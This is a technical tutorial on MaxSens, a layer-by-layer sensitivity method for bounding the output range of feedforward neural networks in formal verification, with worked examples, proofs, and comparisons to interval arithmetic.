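# Bounding the output range of a neural network by computing node sensitivities layer by layer

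## What an output range is and why testing cannot establish it

Output range analysis computes guaranteed limits on what a neural network can output when its inputs may take any value in a known set. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software mathematically. Engineers want such limits when a network steers a machine or warns a pilot. One well-known test case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks take in the speed and course of two aircraft and output an advisory to turn or to carry on. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks. One is that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, which covers infinitely many situations.

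One family of methods works through the network a layer at a time. These methods use limits on the values entering a layer to compute limits on every node in it, then use those results as the starting point for the next layer. Weiming Xiang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University introduced the version covered here in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* in August 2017, and a journal version followed in 2018. The paper's main routine is called MaxSensitivity. The shorter name MaxSens, now the usual one, appears in a survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Liu, Strong and colleagues. According to a table caption in the survey, they named any method that lacked a name, so the label is probably theirs.

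### The network and the outputs it can reach

A feedforward network is a chain of layers of nodes in which values only move forward. Each node multiplies every value it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The node applies an activation function to this total, called its pre-activation, and sends the result to the next layer. In matrix form, a layer with weights W, biases b and activation function f turns incoming values z into f(Wz + b). The whole network is a function F, the composition of its layers.

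The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent are smooth alternatives. None of the three decreases as its input grows, and this monotonicity is the only condition Xiang and colleagues place on the activation function.

Verification starts after training, when every weight and bias has a fixed, known value. F is therefore an ordinary function with a formula that one could write out, but the formula is very long and highly nonlinear.

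A network with a single node can illustrate most of the ideas. Suppose the node has one input x, which ranges from 0 to 1, a weight of 10, a bias of −9 and a ReLU, so its output is y = max(0, 10x − 9). The output stays at 0 until x reaches 0.9, then rises steeply to 1 at x = 1.

The output reachable set is the set of all outputs that a network produces from a given input set. With X for the input set, it is

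Y = { F(x) : x ∈ X }.

For the one-node network, Y is the interval [0, 1]. For a network with hundreds of nodes, computing Y exactly is usually infeasible, so the practical aim is to find an over-approximation, a set Ỹ that contains all of Y and perhaps more. Xiang and colleagues call this "output reachable set estimation". The set of all real numbers would qualify, so Ỹ must also be small to be useful. An output range is an over-approximation with one guaranteed lower bound and one guaranteed upper bound for each output. Geometrically, it is a box, because each output has its own interval, independent of the others.

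To turn this into a statement about safety, one writes down the set S of acceptable outputs. The network is safe on X if no reachable output lies outside S:

Y ∩ ¬S = ∅.

For a controller, S might be a set of positions a machine is allowed to occupy. For an image classifier, Liu and colleagues take X to be all images within a small distance of a given one, and S to be the outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label. If the condition holds, no change within that distance can alter the classification.

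An over-approximation is enough to prove the condition. If Ỹ contains no unsafe point, then neither does Y, because Y lies inside Ỹ. But an unsafe point in Ỹ does not prove that Y contains one, because the point may lie outside Y. Suppose a method returns the range [−1, 1] for the one-node network. This over-approximation is loose but correct, and it proves that the output never exceeds 1.5. It cannot prove that the output stays above −0.5, because the range includes lower values. The output does stay above −0.5, since a ReLU never produces a negative number.

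The teaching code that accompanies the survey by Liu and colleagues returns "violated" whenever the computed set is not contained in S, even when the method over-approximates. Liu and colleagues warn in the survey that the property may still hold when an over-approximating method returns this result.

### What a finite number of runs leaves open

The obvious alternative is to test the network by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. A single input from X with an unsafe output is enough to disprove safety. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that testing also takes far less computation than verification and works on much larger networks, but provides no provable guarantee.

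Testing can miss unacceptable outputs even in a network with one node. Suppose we test the network y = max(0, 10x − 9) at the midpoints of ten equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1. The first nine outputs are 0 and the last is 0.5. If the highest acceptable output is 0.6, all ten tests pass, but every input above 0.96 gives an output above that limit.

More tests would expose this particular fault, but they cannot remove the problem, because for any finite list of test inputs there is a network that behaves perfectly on all of them and badly somewhere in between. In a network with one input, three ReLU nodes are enough to build a spike of any height inside a gap of any width. Sharp local changes also occur in practice. Huang and colleagues reproduce an example in which a classifier labels an image of a green traffic light as red after a change to a single pixel.

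Xiang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the position of a robotic arm's end from the angles of its two joints, using only angles between 75 and 105 degrees. They then wanted to guarantee that the network's outputs would stay within a safe area for angles from 60 to 120 degrees, which included angles absent from the training data. Their first, coarse over-approximation of the outputs extended beyond the safe area, so it could not establish whether the network was safe. None of 5,000 random simulations gave an unsafe output, but they called the network safe only after a finer computation produced an over-approximation that fitted inside the safe area.

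Five thousand clean runs are evidence that the unsafe share of the input set is plausibly small, but they don't show that it is zero. If the draws were independent and uniform, and 0.06 per cent of the input set were unsafe, all five thousand runs would be clean only about one time in twenty. In use, however, an adversary or an unlucky sequence of manoeuvres need not pick inputs uniformly.

### Maximum sensitivity

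Test results do not limit how fast the output can change between test points. The weights contain the information needed to find such a limit, but testing does not use them for this. Suppose one run gives the output at a point x, and a separate calculation shows that no input within a distance δ of x can shift the output by more than ε. Together, they bound the output for every input in that region. If finitely many such regions cover X, a finite number of runs, with these calculations, bounds the output over all of X.

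Xiang and colleagues call the required number the maximum sensitivity. It is the largest change in any output when every input moves by at most δ from a given point:

ε(x, δ) = max ‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖∞ over all Δx with ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ δ.

The infinity norm, written ‖·‖∞, is the largest absolute value among the entries of a vector. Using it for the inputs lets each one move up or down by as much as δ, whatever the others do, so the region around x is a cube with sides of length 2δ. Using it for the outputs gives a single bound on how far any of them can move, so an output that hardly moves gets the same margin as the one that moves most.

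For the one-node network at x = 0.5 with δ = 0.5, the output at the centre is 0 and the maximum sensitivity is 1, so the guaranteed range is 0 ± 1, the same loose range [−1, 1] as before. It is loose because the margin applies on both sides of the centre's output, although the true output only moves upwards. Dividing the input range into ten smaller regions, each with δ = 0.05 around its midpoint, gives a tighter result. The maximum sensitivity is 0 in the first nine regions and 0.5 in the last, and the ten ranges together give [0, 1], which is exact. This range exceeds the limit of 0.6 that the runs at the same ten midpoints had seemed to confirm.

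For a single layer, the calculation uses the smallest and largest pre-activation of each node and gives the exact maximum sensitivity. For several layers in a chain, it generally gives only an upper bound, though Xiang and colleagues call both results the maximum sensitivity. The proof remains valid because a margin larger than necessary still covers every reachable output.

The word "sensitivity" has two other meanings in work on neural networks, and neither can take the place of this one.

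In its older meaning, sensitivity is an average. In papers from 2001 and 2003, X. Zeng and D. S. Yeung studied the expected deviation of a network's output when its inputs or weights deviate, taken over an interval of possible values. According to Xiang and colleagues, such measures work well for improving learning algorithms or choosing a network's architecture, but they are unsound as a basis for safety verification. A safety proof has to cover the largest deviation, which can be much larger than the average. In the one-node network, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, the output differs from its value at 0.5 by 0.05 on average, but the largest difference is twenty times that.

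The other meaning is a rate of change. At a single point, this is the derivative. For the one-node network at x = 0.5, the derivative is 0, which would suggest that the output does not change at all. Over a set, the rate is described by a Lipschitz constant, which bounds the ratio of output change to input change for every pair of points in the set. The smallest such bound here is 10, the slope of the steep part.

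A Lipschitz constant does give a provable output range. Huang and colleagues show that, for a constant L, the output for every input within distance d of x lies between F(x) − L·d and F(x) + L·d. For the one-node network with d = 0.5, this gives 0 ± 5, which is correct but five times wider than the range from the maximum sensitivity, because the rule assumes the steepest slope over the whole distance. The maximum sensitivity is an amount of output change and depends on δ, whereas the Lipschitz constant is a ratio, so Liu and colleagues are imprecise when they describe sensitivity as "equivalent to the Lipschitz constant". The two satisfy ε(x, δ) ≤ L·δ, provided that L uses the same norms and holds throughout the region.

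### Why nobody simply computes the exact answer

Over-approximation is useful because the exact question is hard. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known algorithm solves every instance of even one of them in polynomial time.

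The question is whether any allowed input leads to an output in a given set. If that set is the unsafe region, any such input is a certificate that the network is unsafe. Proving safety requires showing that no such input exists, and no comparably short certificate for this is known to exist in general.

The difficulty comes from the activation functions. A ReLU node is either active, passing its pre-activation through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can answer the question in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Each ACAS Xu network in the experiments of Katz and colleagues has 300 such nodes, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many of these are impossible or irrelevant, and Katz and colleagues found that their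 algorithm could leave many nodes out of the search. NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not imply that every network is hard to analyze.

The original proof had two gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it set no limit on how many digits the certificate might need, so it did not guarantee that the certificate could be checked quickly. The other half of the proof translated a standard problem in logic into a network, but the way it represented "true" and "false" by real numbers was faulty. A later, extended version by Katz and colleagues fixed only the second gap. Sälzer and Lange fixed both, so the claim holds.

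They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Restricting attention to shallow or otherwise simple networks therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general. If the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, which confirms that the difficulty comes from the combinations of node states.

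A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether a property holds. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, aims to be both, but its running time may grow exponentially. MaxSens is sound but not complete. It computes only a lower and an upper bound for each node, ignoring which nodes can be active together, so the work for one region of inputs grows with the number of weights rather than the number of combinations of active nodes.

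## Finding the largest and smallest value of each node in one layer

To bound a whole network, MaxSens first needs the maximum sensitivity of one layer around a known point x. Xiang and colleagues state this as a single maximisation, problem (7) of their paper:

ε(x, δ) = max ‖f(W(x + Δx) + b) − f(Wx + b)‖∞ over all Δx with ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ δ.

A general-purpose optimiser could fail to find the global maximum, because the activation function f is nonlinear and the problem may have several local maxima. If the optimiser stopped at a smaller maximum, the margin would be too small and the bound unsound. Xiang and colleagues avoid this risk by splitting the task into four easier problems, numbered (8) to (11).

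### The four problems

Problems (8) and (9) deal with one node at a time and leave the activation function aside. Let w be the node's weights, which form one row of W, and let b now stand for the bias of that node alone. At the centre x, the node's pre-activation is β₀ = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Problem (8) finds the largest pre-activation in the cube of allowed inputs, and problem (9) finds the smallest:

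β_max = max w·(x + Δx) + b over all Δx with ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ δ,

β_min = min w·(x + Δx) + b over all Δx with ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ δ.

Both problems are linear programs, since the objective is linear and the only constraint is that each entry of Δx lies between −δ and δ. Linear programs are convex, so every local optimum is also a global one, and a solver cannot return a merely local optimum as it could for problem (7).

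Problem (10) brings in the activation function. It compares the node's output at each of the two extremes with its output at the centre, and keeps the larger deviation:

γ = max { |f(β_max) − f(β₀)|, |f(β_min) − f(β₀)| }.

The layer's maximum sensitivity, given by problem (11), is then the largest γ among its nodes. Neither problem needs a solver, because (10) only requires comparing two numbers and (11) finding the largest entry in a finite list.

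For the one-node network y = max(0, 10x − 9) at x = 0.5 with δ = 0.5, the pre-activation is −4 at the centre, with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −9. The ReLU maps these to 0, 1 and 0, so γ = 1, which matches the maximum sensitivity given earlier.

### Why the result is exact for one layer

Xiang and colleagues state without a written proof that the four problems give the maximum sensitivity of a single layer. The proof is short.

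For any allowed input, a node's pre-activation β lies between β_min and β_max. Because f never decreases, f(β) lies between f(β_min) and f(β_max), and so does the centre's output f(β₀). The distance from f(β₀) to f(β) therefore cannot exceed γ, the larger of the distances from f(β₀) to f(β_min) and to f(β_max). Some allowed input produces a deviation of γ, because the node's pre-activation equals β_min at one point of the cube and β_max at another. So γ is exactly the largest deviation of that node.

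The infinity norm of the layer's deviation is the largest deviation of any single node. To maximise it over all inputs, one can maximise each node's deviation separately and take the largest result, because the order of the two maximisations does not matter. Problem (11) does this, which completes the proof.

Two nodes may need different inputs to reach their largest deviations. This doesn't loosen the bound here, because the norm depends on only one node at a time, but it does once a later layer adds the nodes' values together. The proof doesn't use continuity, so it covers a step function as well as a ReLU.

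### A formula in place of the solver

Xiang and colleagues suggest solving problems (8) and (9) with standard tools such as Matlab's linprog, but add that one can work out the expressions for the solutions in advance. The derivation takes only a few lines. Moving the input by Δx changes the pre-activation by

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₙΔxₙ.

Each Δxⱼ can take any value between −δ and δ, whatever the others do, so one can maximise each term on its own. If wⱼ is positive, the best choice is Δxⱼ = δ, and if wⱼ is negative, it is Δxⱼ = −δ. Either way the term contributes δ|wⱼ|. The minimum uses the opposite choices, so

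β_max = w·x + b + δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

β_min = w·x + b − δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

With n inputs, the cube has 2ⁿ corners, but the signs of the weights show which corner gives a node its largest or smallest value, so no search is needed. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) does the same calculation with two inner products, one with the weights and one with their absolute values, and credits the method to Gowal and colleagues (2018).

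The inputs can have different radii. If input j can move by rⱼ, then rⱼ|wⱼ| replaces δ|wⱼ| in the sum, and the cube becomes a general box. Liu and colleagues use this version in their code. They point out that f(β_min) and f(β_max) are the same node bounds that come from interval arithmetic, which uses lower and upper bounds in place of single numbers. For one layer, the chain of optimisation problems is therefore equivalent to doing interval arithmetic and then measuring how far the bounds lie from the centre's output.

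Huang and colleagues write in their survey that the maximum sensitivity "can be reduced to a MILP problem". A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The original method has no such variables. All the unknowns in (8) and (9) are real numbers, and the choices in (10) and (11) need only comparisons. The distinction matters for computation time, because algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, whereas MILP is NP-hard. The encoding that Huang and colleagues refer to also describes only ReLU layers, while the method of Xiang and colleagues accepts smooth activation functions too.

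### The hidden layer of a published example

Xiang and colleagues first try their method on a small network with random weights. It has two inputs, a hidden layer of five nodes with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activation, and two outputs. Both inputs range from 0 to 1. One region in the example is the square with centre (0.5, 0.5) and δ = 0.1, so each input runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

The first hidden node has weights −0.9507 and −0.7680 and bias 1.1836. Its pre-activation at the centre is

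0.5 × (−0.9507 − 0.7680) + 1.1836 ≈ 0.3243,

and it can move in either direction by

0.1 × (0.9507 + 0.7680) ≈ 0.1719.

The pre-activation therefore ranges from 0.1524 to 0.4961. Applying tanh gives 0.1512 at the lower end, 0.3133 at the centre and 0.4591 at the upper end. The output can fall by up to 0.1621 or rise by up to 0.1457 from its centre value, so γ is the larger of the two, 0.1621. The same steps for all five nodes give the values below, with the deviations computed before rounding.

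| Node | Weights | Bias | Pre-activation | Lowest output | Output at centre | Highest output | Largest deviation γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9507, −0.7680 | 1.1836 | 0.3243 ± 0.1719 | 0.1512 | 0.3133 | 0.4591 | 0.1621 |
| 2 | 0.9707, 0.0270 | −0.9087 | −0.4099 ± 0.0998 | −0.4696 | −0.3883 | −0.3005 | 0.0878 |
| 3 | −0.6876, −0.0626 | −0.3463 | −0.7214 ± 0.0750 | −0.6620 | −0.6178 | −0.5692 | 0.0485 |
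| 4 | 0.4301, 0.1724 | 0.2626 | 0.5639 ± 0.0603 | 0.4649 | 0.5108 | 0.5540 | 0.0459 |
| 5 | 0.7408, −0.7948 | −0.6768 | −0.7038 ± 0.1536 | −0.6949 | −0.6068 | −0.5007 | 0.1061 |

The layer's maximum sensitivity is 0.1621, the deviation of node 1. Since both of that node's weights are negative, its output is lowest when both inputs are at their largest. Running the layer at (0.6, 0.6) gives 0.1512 for node 1, which confirms that the bound is exact.

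Node 5 shows why the formula uses absolute values. Its two weights almost cancel, so raising both inputs by 0.1 lowers its pre-activation by only 0.0054. Raising the first input and lowering the second by the same amount changes it by 0.1536, nearly thirty times as much. Testing a few points along the diagonal where both inputs rise together would therefore suggest that the node hardly responds to its inputs.

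In all five nodes, the larger deviation is towards zero, where tanh is steepest. The single number 0.1621 is the right answer to problem (7), but it describes most of the nodes poorly. It does not show this asymmetry, and it is about three and a half times the largest deviation of node 4.

### Other norms and other input sets

The cube suits inputs that vary independently. Sometimes the limit applies to the total size of the change instead, for example to its Euclidean length. Problem (8) then asks for the maximum of w·Δx over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ₚ ≤ δ, where the p-norm is

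‖Δx‖ₚ = (|Δx₁|ᵖ + … + |Δxₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Here p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and the infinity norm is the limit as p grows. The answer uses the dual norm, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) defines as

‖w‖\* = sup { w·y : ‖y‖ ≤ 1 }.

In words, it is the largest value that w·y can take when y has norm at most 1. Substituting y = Δx/δ turns problem (8) into exactly this question, multiplied by δ. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so

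β_max = w·x + b + δ‖w‖_q and β_min = w·x + b − δ‖w‖_q.

For p = ∞, q is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the formula for the cube. For p = 2, q is also 2. For p = 1, q is infinite and ‖w‖_q is the largest absolute weight. With δ = 0.1, the pre-activation of node 1 can change by up to 0.1719 in the cube, by up to 0.1222 if the limit applies to the Euclidean length, and by up to 0.0951 if it applies to the sum of the absolute changes.

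The same step is common in methods that replace the whole network with linear bounds, because they also end by maximising a linear function over the input set. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses it for this purpose. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) uses it instead of a linear programming solver, and allows each coordinate its own radius by multiplying each weight by the radius of its input before taking the q-norm.

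In MaxSens, only the first layer would need this change. The method measures that layer's output deviation in the infinity norm, so the next layer's input region is a cube again.

No comparable formula exists for a general polytope, a region that a finite set of linear inequalities Cz ≤ d encloses. The inequalities can tie the inputs together, so one can no longer choose the best value for each input separately. Following Liu and colleagues, one can instead find the two bounds with a pair of linear programs per node:

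β_max = max w·z + b subject to Cz ≤ d, and β_min = min w·z + b subject to Cz ≤ d.

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The proof of exactness relies only on the node reaching both extremes somewhere in the input set, not on the set's shape.

A linear program can give tighter node bounds than a box around the input set, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the two inputs still run from 0.4 to 0.6, but their sum cannot exceed 1. This rules out the corner (0.6, 0.6), where node 1 had its lowest output. The lowest pre-activation now occurs at (0.6, 0.4) and is 0.3060 instead of 0.1524. The highest is unchanged, so the node's largest deviation falls from 0.1621 to 0.1457. The smallest box around this polytope is the full square, so using the box would give the original bounds. The teaching code of Liu and colleagues nevertheless uses a box for its general node bounds, which avoids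 solving two linear programs per node. MaxSens itself avoids linear programs by covering the input set with small cubes.

### Activation functions that are not monotone

The proof relied on one property of the activation function, that f(β) always lies between f(β_min) and f(β_max). Some popular functions lack it. SiLU, also called Swish, is

SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

GELU has a similar shape, with the formula that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives in its benchmark of activation functions:

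GELU(t) = t · ½(1 + erf(t/√2)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. For large positive t, both are close to t. For negative t, both dip below zero and then climb back towards it.

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) explains why SiLU must switch from decreasing to increasing. SiLU is continuous and negative for every negative t, but it approaches zero as t goes to minus infinity, so it must reach its lowest value at a finite point. That point is t ≈ −1.2785, where the value is about −0.278. For GELU, setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum of about −0.170 at t ≈ −0.752.

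Suppose a SiLU node has a pre-activation of −4 at the centre and a range from −8 to 0. Its output is −0.072 at the centre, −0.003 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. Problem (10) then gives a deviation of 0.072, so the supposedly guaranteed output range is −0.144 to 0. But at a pre-activation of −1.2785 the node outputs −0.278, so the true deviation is 0.207, almost three times as large. A verifier that used this range could declare an unsafe network safe.

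The error affects only nodes whose range has the turning point in its interior. At other nodes the function is monotone over the range, and problem (10) gives the right answer even if the function is decreasing, because it compares absolute differences. Many nodes in a network could therefore have correct bounds while a few have wrong ones, with nothing to indicate the error. Liu and colleagues list MaxSens in their comparison as suitable for any activation function, although they assume monotone ones throughout, and their printed routine for one layer does not check for monotonicity.

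The fix is to evaluate the function at its turning point as well as at the two ends of the input range. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) gives a rule for functions that fall to a global minimum, rise to a global maximum and then fall again, where either turning point may lie at infinity. If the input range contains the minimum point, the lower bound is the function's value there. Otherwise, it is the smaller of the values at the two ends. Similarly, the upper bound is the value at the maximum point if the input range contains it, and otherwise the larger of the two end values. SiLU and GELU fit this description with the maximum at plus infinity, so each has only one turning point to check.

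The list of candidates in problem (10) must also include the turning point whenever it lies between β_min and β_max. The result for a single layer remains exact because the pre-activation takes every value between its two extremes as the input moves through the cube, so some allowed input brings the node to its turning point. If the activation function has several turning points, the list must include each one that lies in this range.

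Meyer's measurements suggest that computing interval bounds for a non-monotonic activation is not computationally expensive. He used his rule to extend interval propagation to SiLU and ran it on 10,000 small random networks. It took an average of 13 microseconds per node, compared with 12 for ReLU and 18 for tanh. Several recent papers still treat monotonicity as a requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) assumes it when computing interval bounds. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) describes interval propagation as limited to monotonic activations and warns that the alternatives might be computationally expensive.

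Enclosing an activation function between straight lines takes more work than computing an interval bound. For GELU, an interval bound needs only the location of the minimum and the function's value there. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), which uses straight lines, treats ranges on one side of zero separately from those that cross it. When the range crosses zero, the upper line joins the two endpoints of the curve, and finding the lower line involves solving equations for points of tangency.

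## Passing the bounds from layer to layer

The calculation for one layer needs only a centre and a radius, so it can be repeated along the whole network. Xiang and colleagues use the centre's output from one layer as the centre for the next, and the layer's maximum sensitivity as the next radius. Their Algorithm 1, the routine called MaxSensitivity, does the following for a network F with L layers, a starting point x and an input radius δ:

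```
MaxSensitivity(F, x, δ)
    for each layer ℓ = 1, …, L
        for each node i in layer ℓ
            solve (8) and (9) with centre x and radius δ  → β_max, β_min
            solve (10) with these two values              → γ_i
        ε ← the largest γ_i in the layer                    (problem 11)
        x ← f_ℓ(W_ℓ x + b_ℓ)
        δ ← ε
    return δ
```

When the loop ends, x is the network's output at the centre, and every output lies within δ of its value there.

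Computing the chain takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network. The sums of absolute weights in the formulas for (8) and (9) don't depend on the input, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every region it examines.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

Solving problem (11) for the last layer gives an upper bound on the maximum sensitivity of the whole network. Xiang and colleagues state that the two are equal, but in general they are not.

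The final margin is never too small. Suppose that every value entering a layer lies within δ of the corresponding value at the centre. The calculation for that layer covers the whole cube of radius δ, so it covers every value that can arrive. The values leaving the layer then lie within ε of the centre's output, and the same argument applies to the next layer, with ε as the new δ. The supposition holds for the first layer by the choice of the input region, so the final margin covers every reachable output, which is all a safety proof needs.

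Equality fails because the cube of values passed to a later layer also contains combinations that no input produces. The proof that the bounds are exact for one layer assumed that each node could reach both its extremes somewhere in the allowed set. From the second layer onwards, those extremes may lie at points of the cube that the network never reaches.

A very small network is enough to show this. Let it have one input x, two identical hidden nodes that both compute tanh(x), and the output

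y = tanh(x) − tanh(x).

The output is 0 for every input, so the true maximum sensitivity is 0. With x = 0 as the centre and δ = 0.5, each hidden node can move by up to tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462, which is the correct sensitivity of the first layer. The output layer's weights are 1 and −1, and the formula multiplies the radius by the sum of their absolute values, giving a bound of 2 × 0.462 ≈ 0.924. To reach that value, one hidden node would have to be at its highest while the other, identical node was at its lowest.

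The gap has no upper limit. If the output weights were 100 and −100, the output would still not change, but the chain would give a margin of 92.4.

The looseness in this example comes only from losing the dependence between nodes. Using one radius for a whole layer can also loosen the bound. Suppose the hidden nodes compute tanh(x) and tanh(x/10), and the output equals the second. With the same centre and radius as before, the output can move by at most tanh(0.05) ≈ 0.050. But the layer's sensitivity is 0.462, which comes from the first node, even though that node doesn't affect the output. The chain assigns this radius to both nodes, so the reported margin is more than nine times too large. Keeping a separate radius for each node would make the margin exact here, but wouldn't tighten it for the twin nodes, whose radii are already equal.

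### Three boxes around the same values

Liu and colleagues compare three ways of enclosing the outputs of a layer. As before, f(β₀) is a node's output at the centre, f(β_min) and f(β_max) are its extreme outputs, and γ is the larger of their two deviations from f(β₀).

| Box | Centre for each node | Radius for each node |
|---|---|---|
| Same radius | f(β₀) | largest γ in the layer |
| Separate radii | f(β₀) | the node's own γ |
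| Tight | ½(f(β_min) + f(β_max)) | ½(f(β_max) − f(β_min)) |

Algorithm 1 uses the box with the same radius for every node in a layer. Liu and colleagues note that this saves memory, since a program stores one radius per layer instead of one per node. Their code stores a full vector anyway, so they saw little to gain and implemented only the other two. The MaxSens program in their survey is therefore more precise than the algorithm it is based on.

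With the tight box, the centre of one box does not have to map to the centre of the next. This helps whenever a node's value can move further in one direction than the other. For the one-node network y = max(0, 10x − 9) with x between 0 and 1, the tight box gives the exact range [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1].

The tight box is ordinary interval arithmetic in a different notation, for a whole network as well as for one layer. Suppose the values entering a layer have lower bounds l and upper bounds u. Interval arithmetic finds the smallest pre-activation by pairing each positive weight with the lower bound of its input and each negative weight with the upper bound. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) writes this by splitting the weight matrix into a part W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and a part W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The lower bound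 on the pre-activations is then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

Now let c = ½(l + u) be the centre of the incoming box and r = ½(u − l) its vector of radii, so that l = c − r and u = c + r. Substituting these gives

W⁺(c − r) + W⁻(c + r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)c − (W⁺ − W⁻)r + b = Wc + b − |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The last step holds because W⁺ + W⁻ is W itself, while W⁺ − W⁻ reverses the sign of every negative weight. The upper bound works the same way and comes to Wc + b + |W|r. These are the solutions of problems (8) and (9) for a box with separate radii.

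The activation function never decreases, so interval arithmetic applies it to the two bounds and obtains f(β_min) and f(β_max), which are also the ends of the tight box. If both methods start with the same input box, they agree after the first layer, and so after every later one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents interval bound propagation in terms of a centre and a radius, which makes the match easy to see.

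The tight box is also never larger than the other two. At a single layer it lies inside the box with separate radii, which lies inside the box with the same radius. A smaller box entering a layer cannot produce a larger one leaving it, so this order holds through any number of layers. Liu and colleagues see a use for the centred version in estimating the sensitivity around a particular point, but there is no reason to prefer it for bounding an output range.

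### The output layer of the published example

The example network of Xiang and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. Its hidden layer had a maximum sensitivity of 0.1621 on the square with centre (0.5, 0.5) and δ = 0.1. The output layer has no activation function beyond the identity, so each output is a weighted sum of the five hidden values plus a bias. For the second output, the weights are

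1.4436, 0.0824, 0.8721, 0.1490 and −1.9154,

and the bias is −0.4827. At the centre of the square, this output is 0.637.

With one radius for the whole hidden layer, the margin is that radius times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.16213 × 4.4625 ≈ 0.724. The same calculation for the first output gives 0.704, so Algorithm 1 returns the larger value, 0.724, for the network.

With separate radii, each weight multiplies the deviation of its own node:

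1.4436 × 0.1621 + 0.0824 × 0.0878 + 0.8721 × 0.0485 + 0.1490 × 0.0459 + 1.9154 × 0.1061 ≈ 0.494.

The tight box replaces each deviation with half the distance between the node's lowest and highest outputs, which lowers the total to 0.462. The last row of the table gives the network's outputs at the four corners of the square. These outputs don't bound the output elsewhere in the square, but they indicate how wide the true range is.

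| Calculation | Range of the second output | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Same radius (Algorithm 1) | −0.086 to 1.361 | 0.724 |
| Separate radii | 0.144 to 1.131 | 0.494 |
| Tight box | 0.148 to 1.072 | 0.462 |
| Four runs at the corners | 0.385 to 0.870 | 0.243 |

If the goal were to prove that this output stays positive, Algorithm 1 would fail on this square and both of the other boxes would succeed.

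A linear estimate agrees with the corner runs. At the centre, the derivative of the output is about −2.390 with respect to the first input and −0.051 with respect to the second. If the network were linear, changing each input by up to 0.1 would move the output by at most 0.1 × (2.390 + 0.051) ≈ 0.244. The output falls by 0.252 at the corner (0.6, 0.6) because the network is not quite linear. The margin from Algorithm 1 is almost three times as large.

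A much cruder calculation gives nearly as tight a bound as Algorithm 1 here. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so a layer can multiply a deviation by at most its largest sum of absolute weights. These sums are 1.7187 for the hidden layer and 4.4625 for the output layer. Multiplying them together and then by δ gives a bound of 0.767, which doesn't depend on the centre. Algorithm 1 improves on this by less than 6 per cent.

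Taking account of the actual curve saves very little because the hidden node with the largest deviation has a pre-activation close to zero, where tanh is steep. Its output moves by 0.1621 when its pre-activation moves by 0.1719. If that node were in the flat part of the curve, its output would hardly move and the saving would be larger. The other four nodes have smaller deviations, but Algorithm 1 discards this information by using a single radius for the whole layer.

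The tight box is still almost twice as wide as the range between the corner values because it ignores the dependence between hidden nodes. The second output reaches its upper limit only if the first hidden node is at its highest and the fifth is at its lowest, since their output weights, the two largest, have opposite signs. But the first node is highest at the input (0.4, 0.4) and the fifth is lowest at (0.4, 0.6), so the second input would have to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once.

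### How the error grows with depth

In a deeper network, each layer receives a box that is already too large and encloses the result in another box. Liu and colleagues warn that over-approximation error accumulates quickly with the number of layers. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the wrapping effect and attributes it to ignoring the relations between nodes.

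For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs can rotate the plane by 45 degrees. All four of its weights are 0.707 or −0.707, so the absolute weights of each node add up to 1.414. (ReLU nodes can do this if their biases are large enough to keep them active, which only adds a constant.) The upright box that encloses the rotated square has sides 1.414 times as long as the square's, and the computed box grows by this factor at each layer. Eight such layers return every input to where it started, so the true output set is the original square, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times too long. After 16 layers they are 256 times too long.

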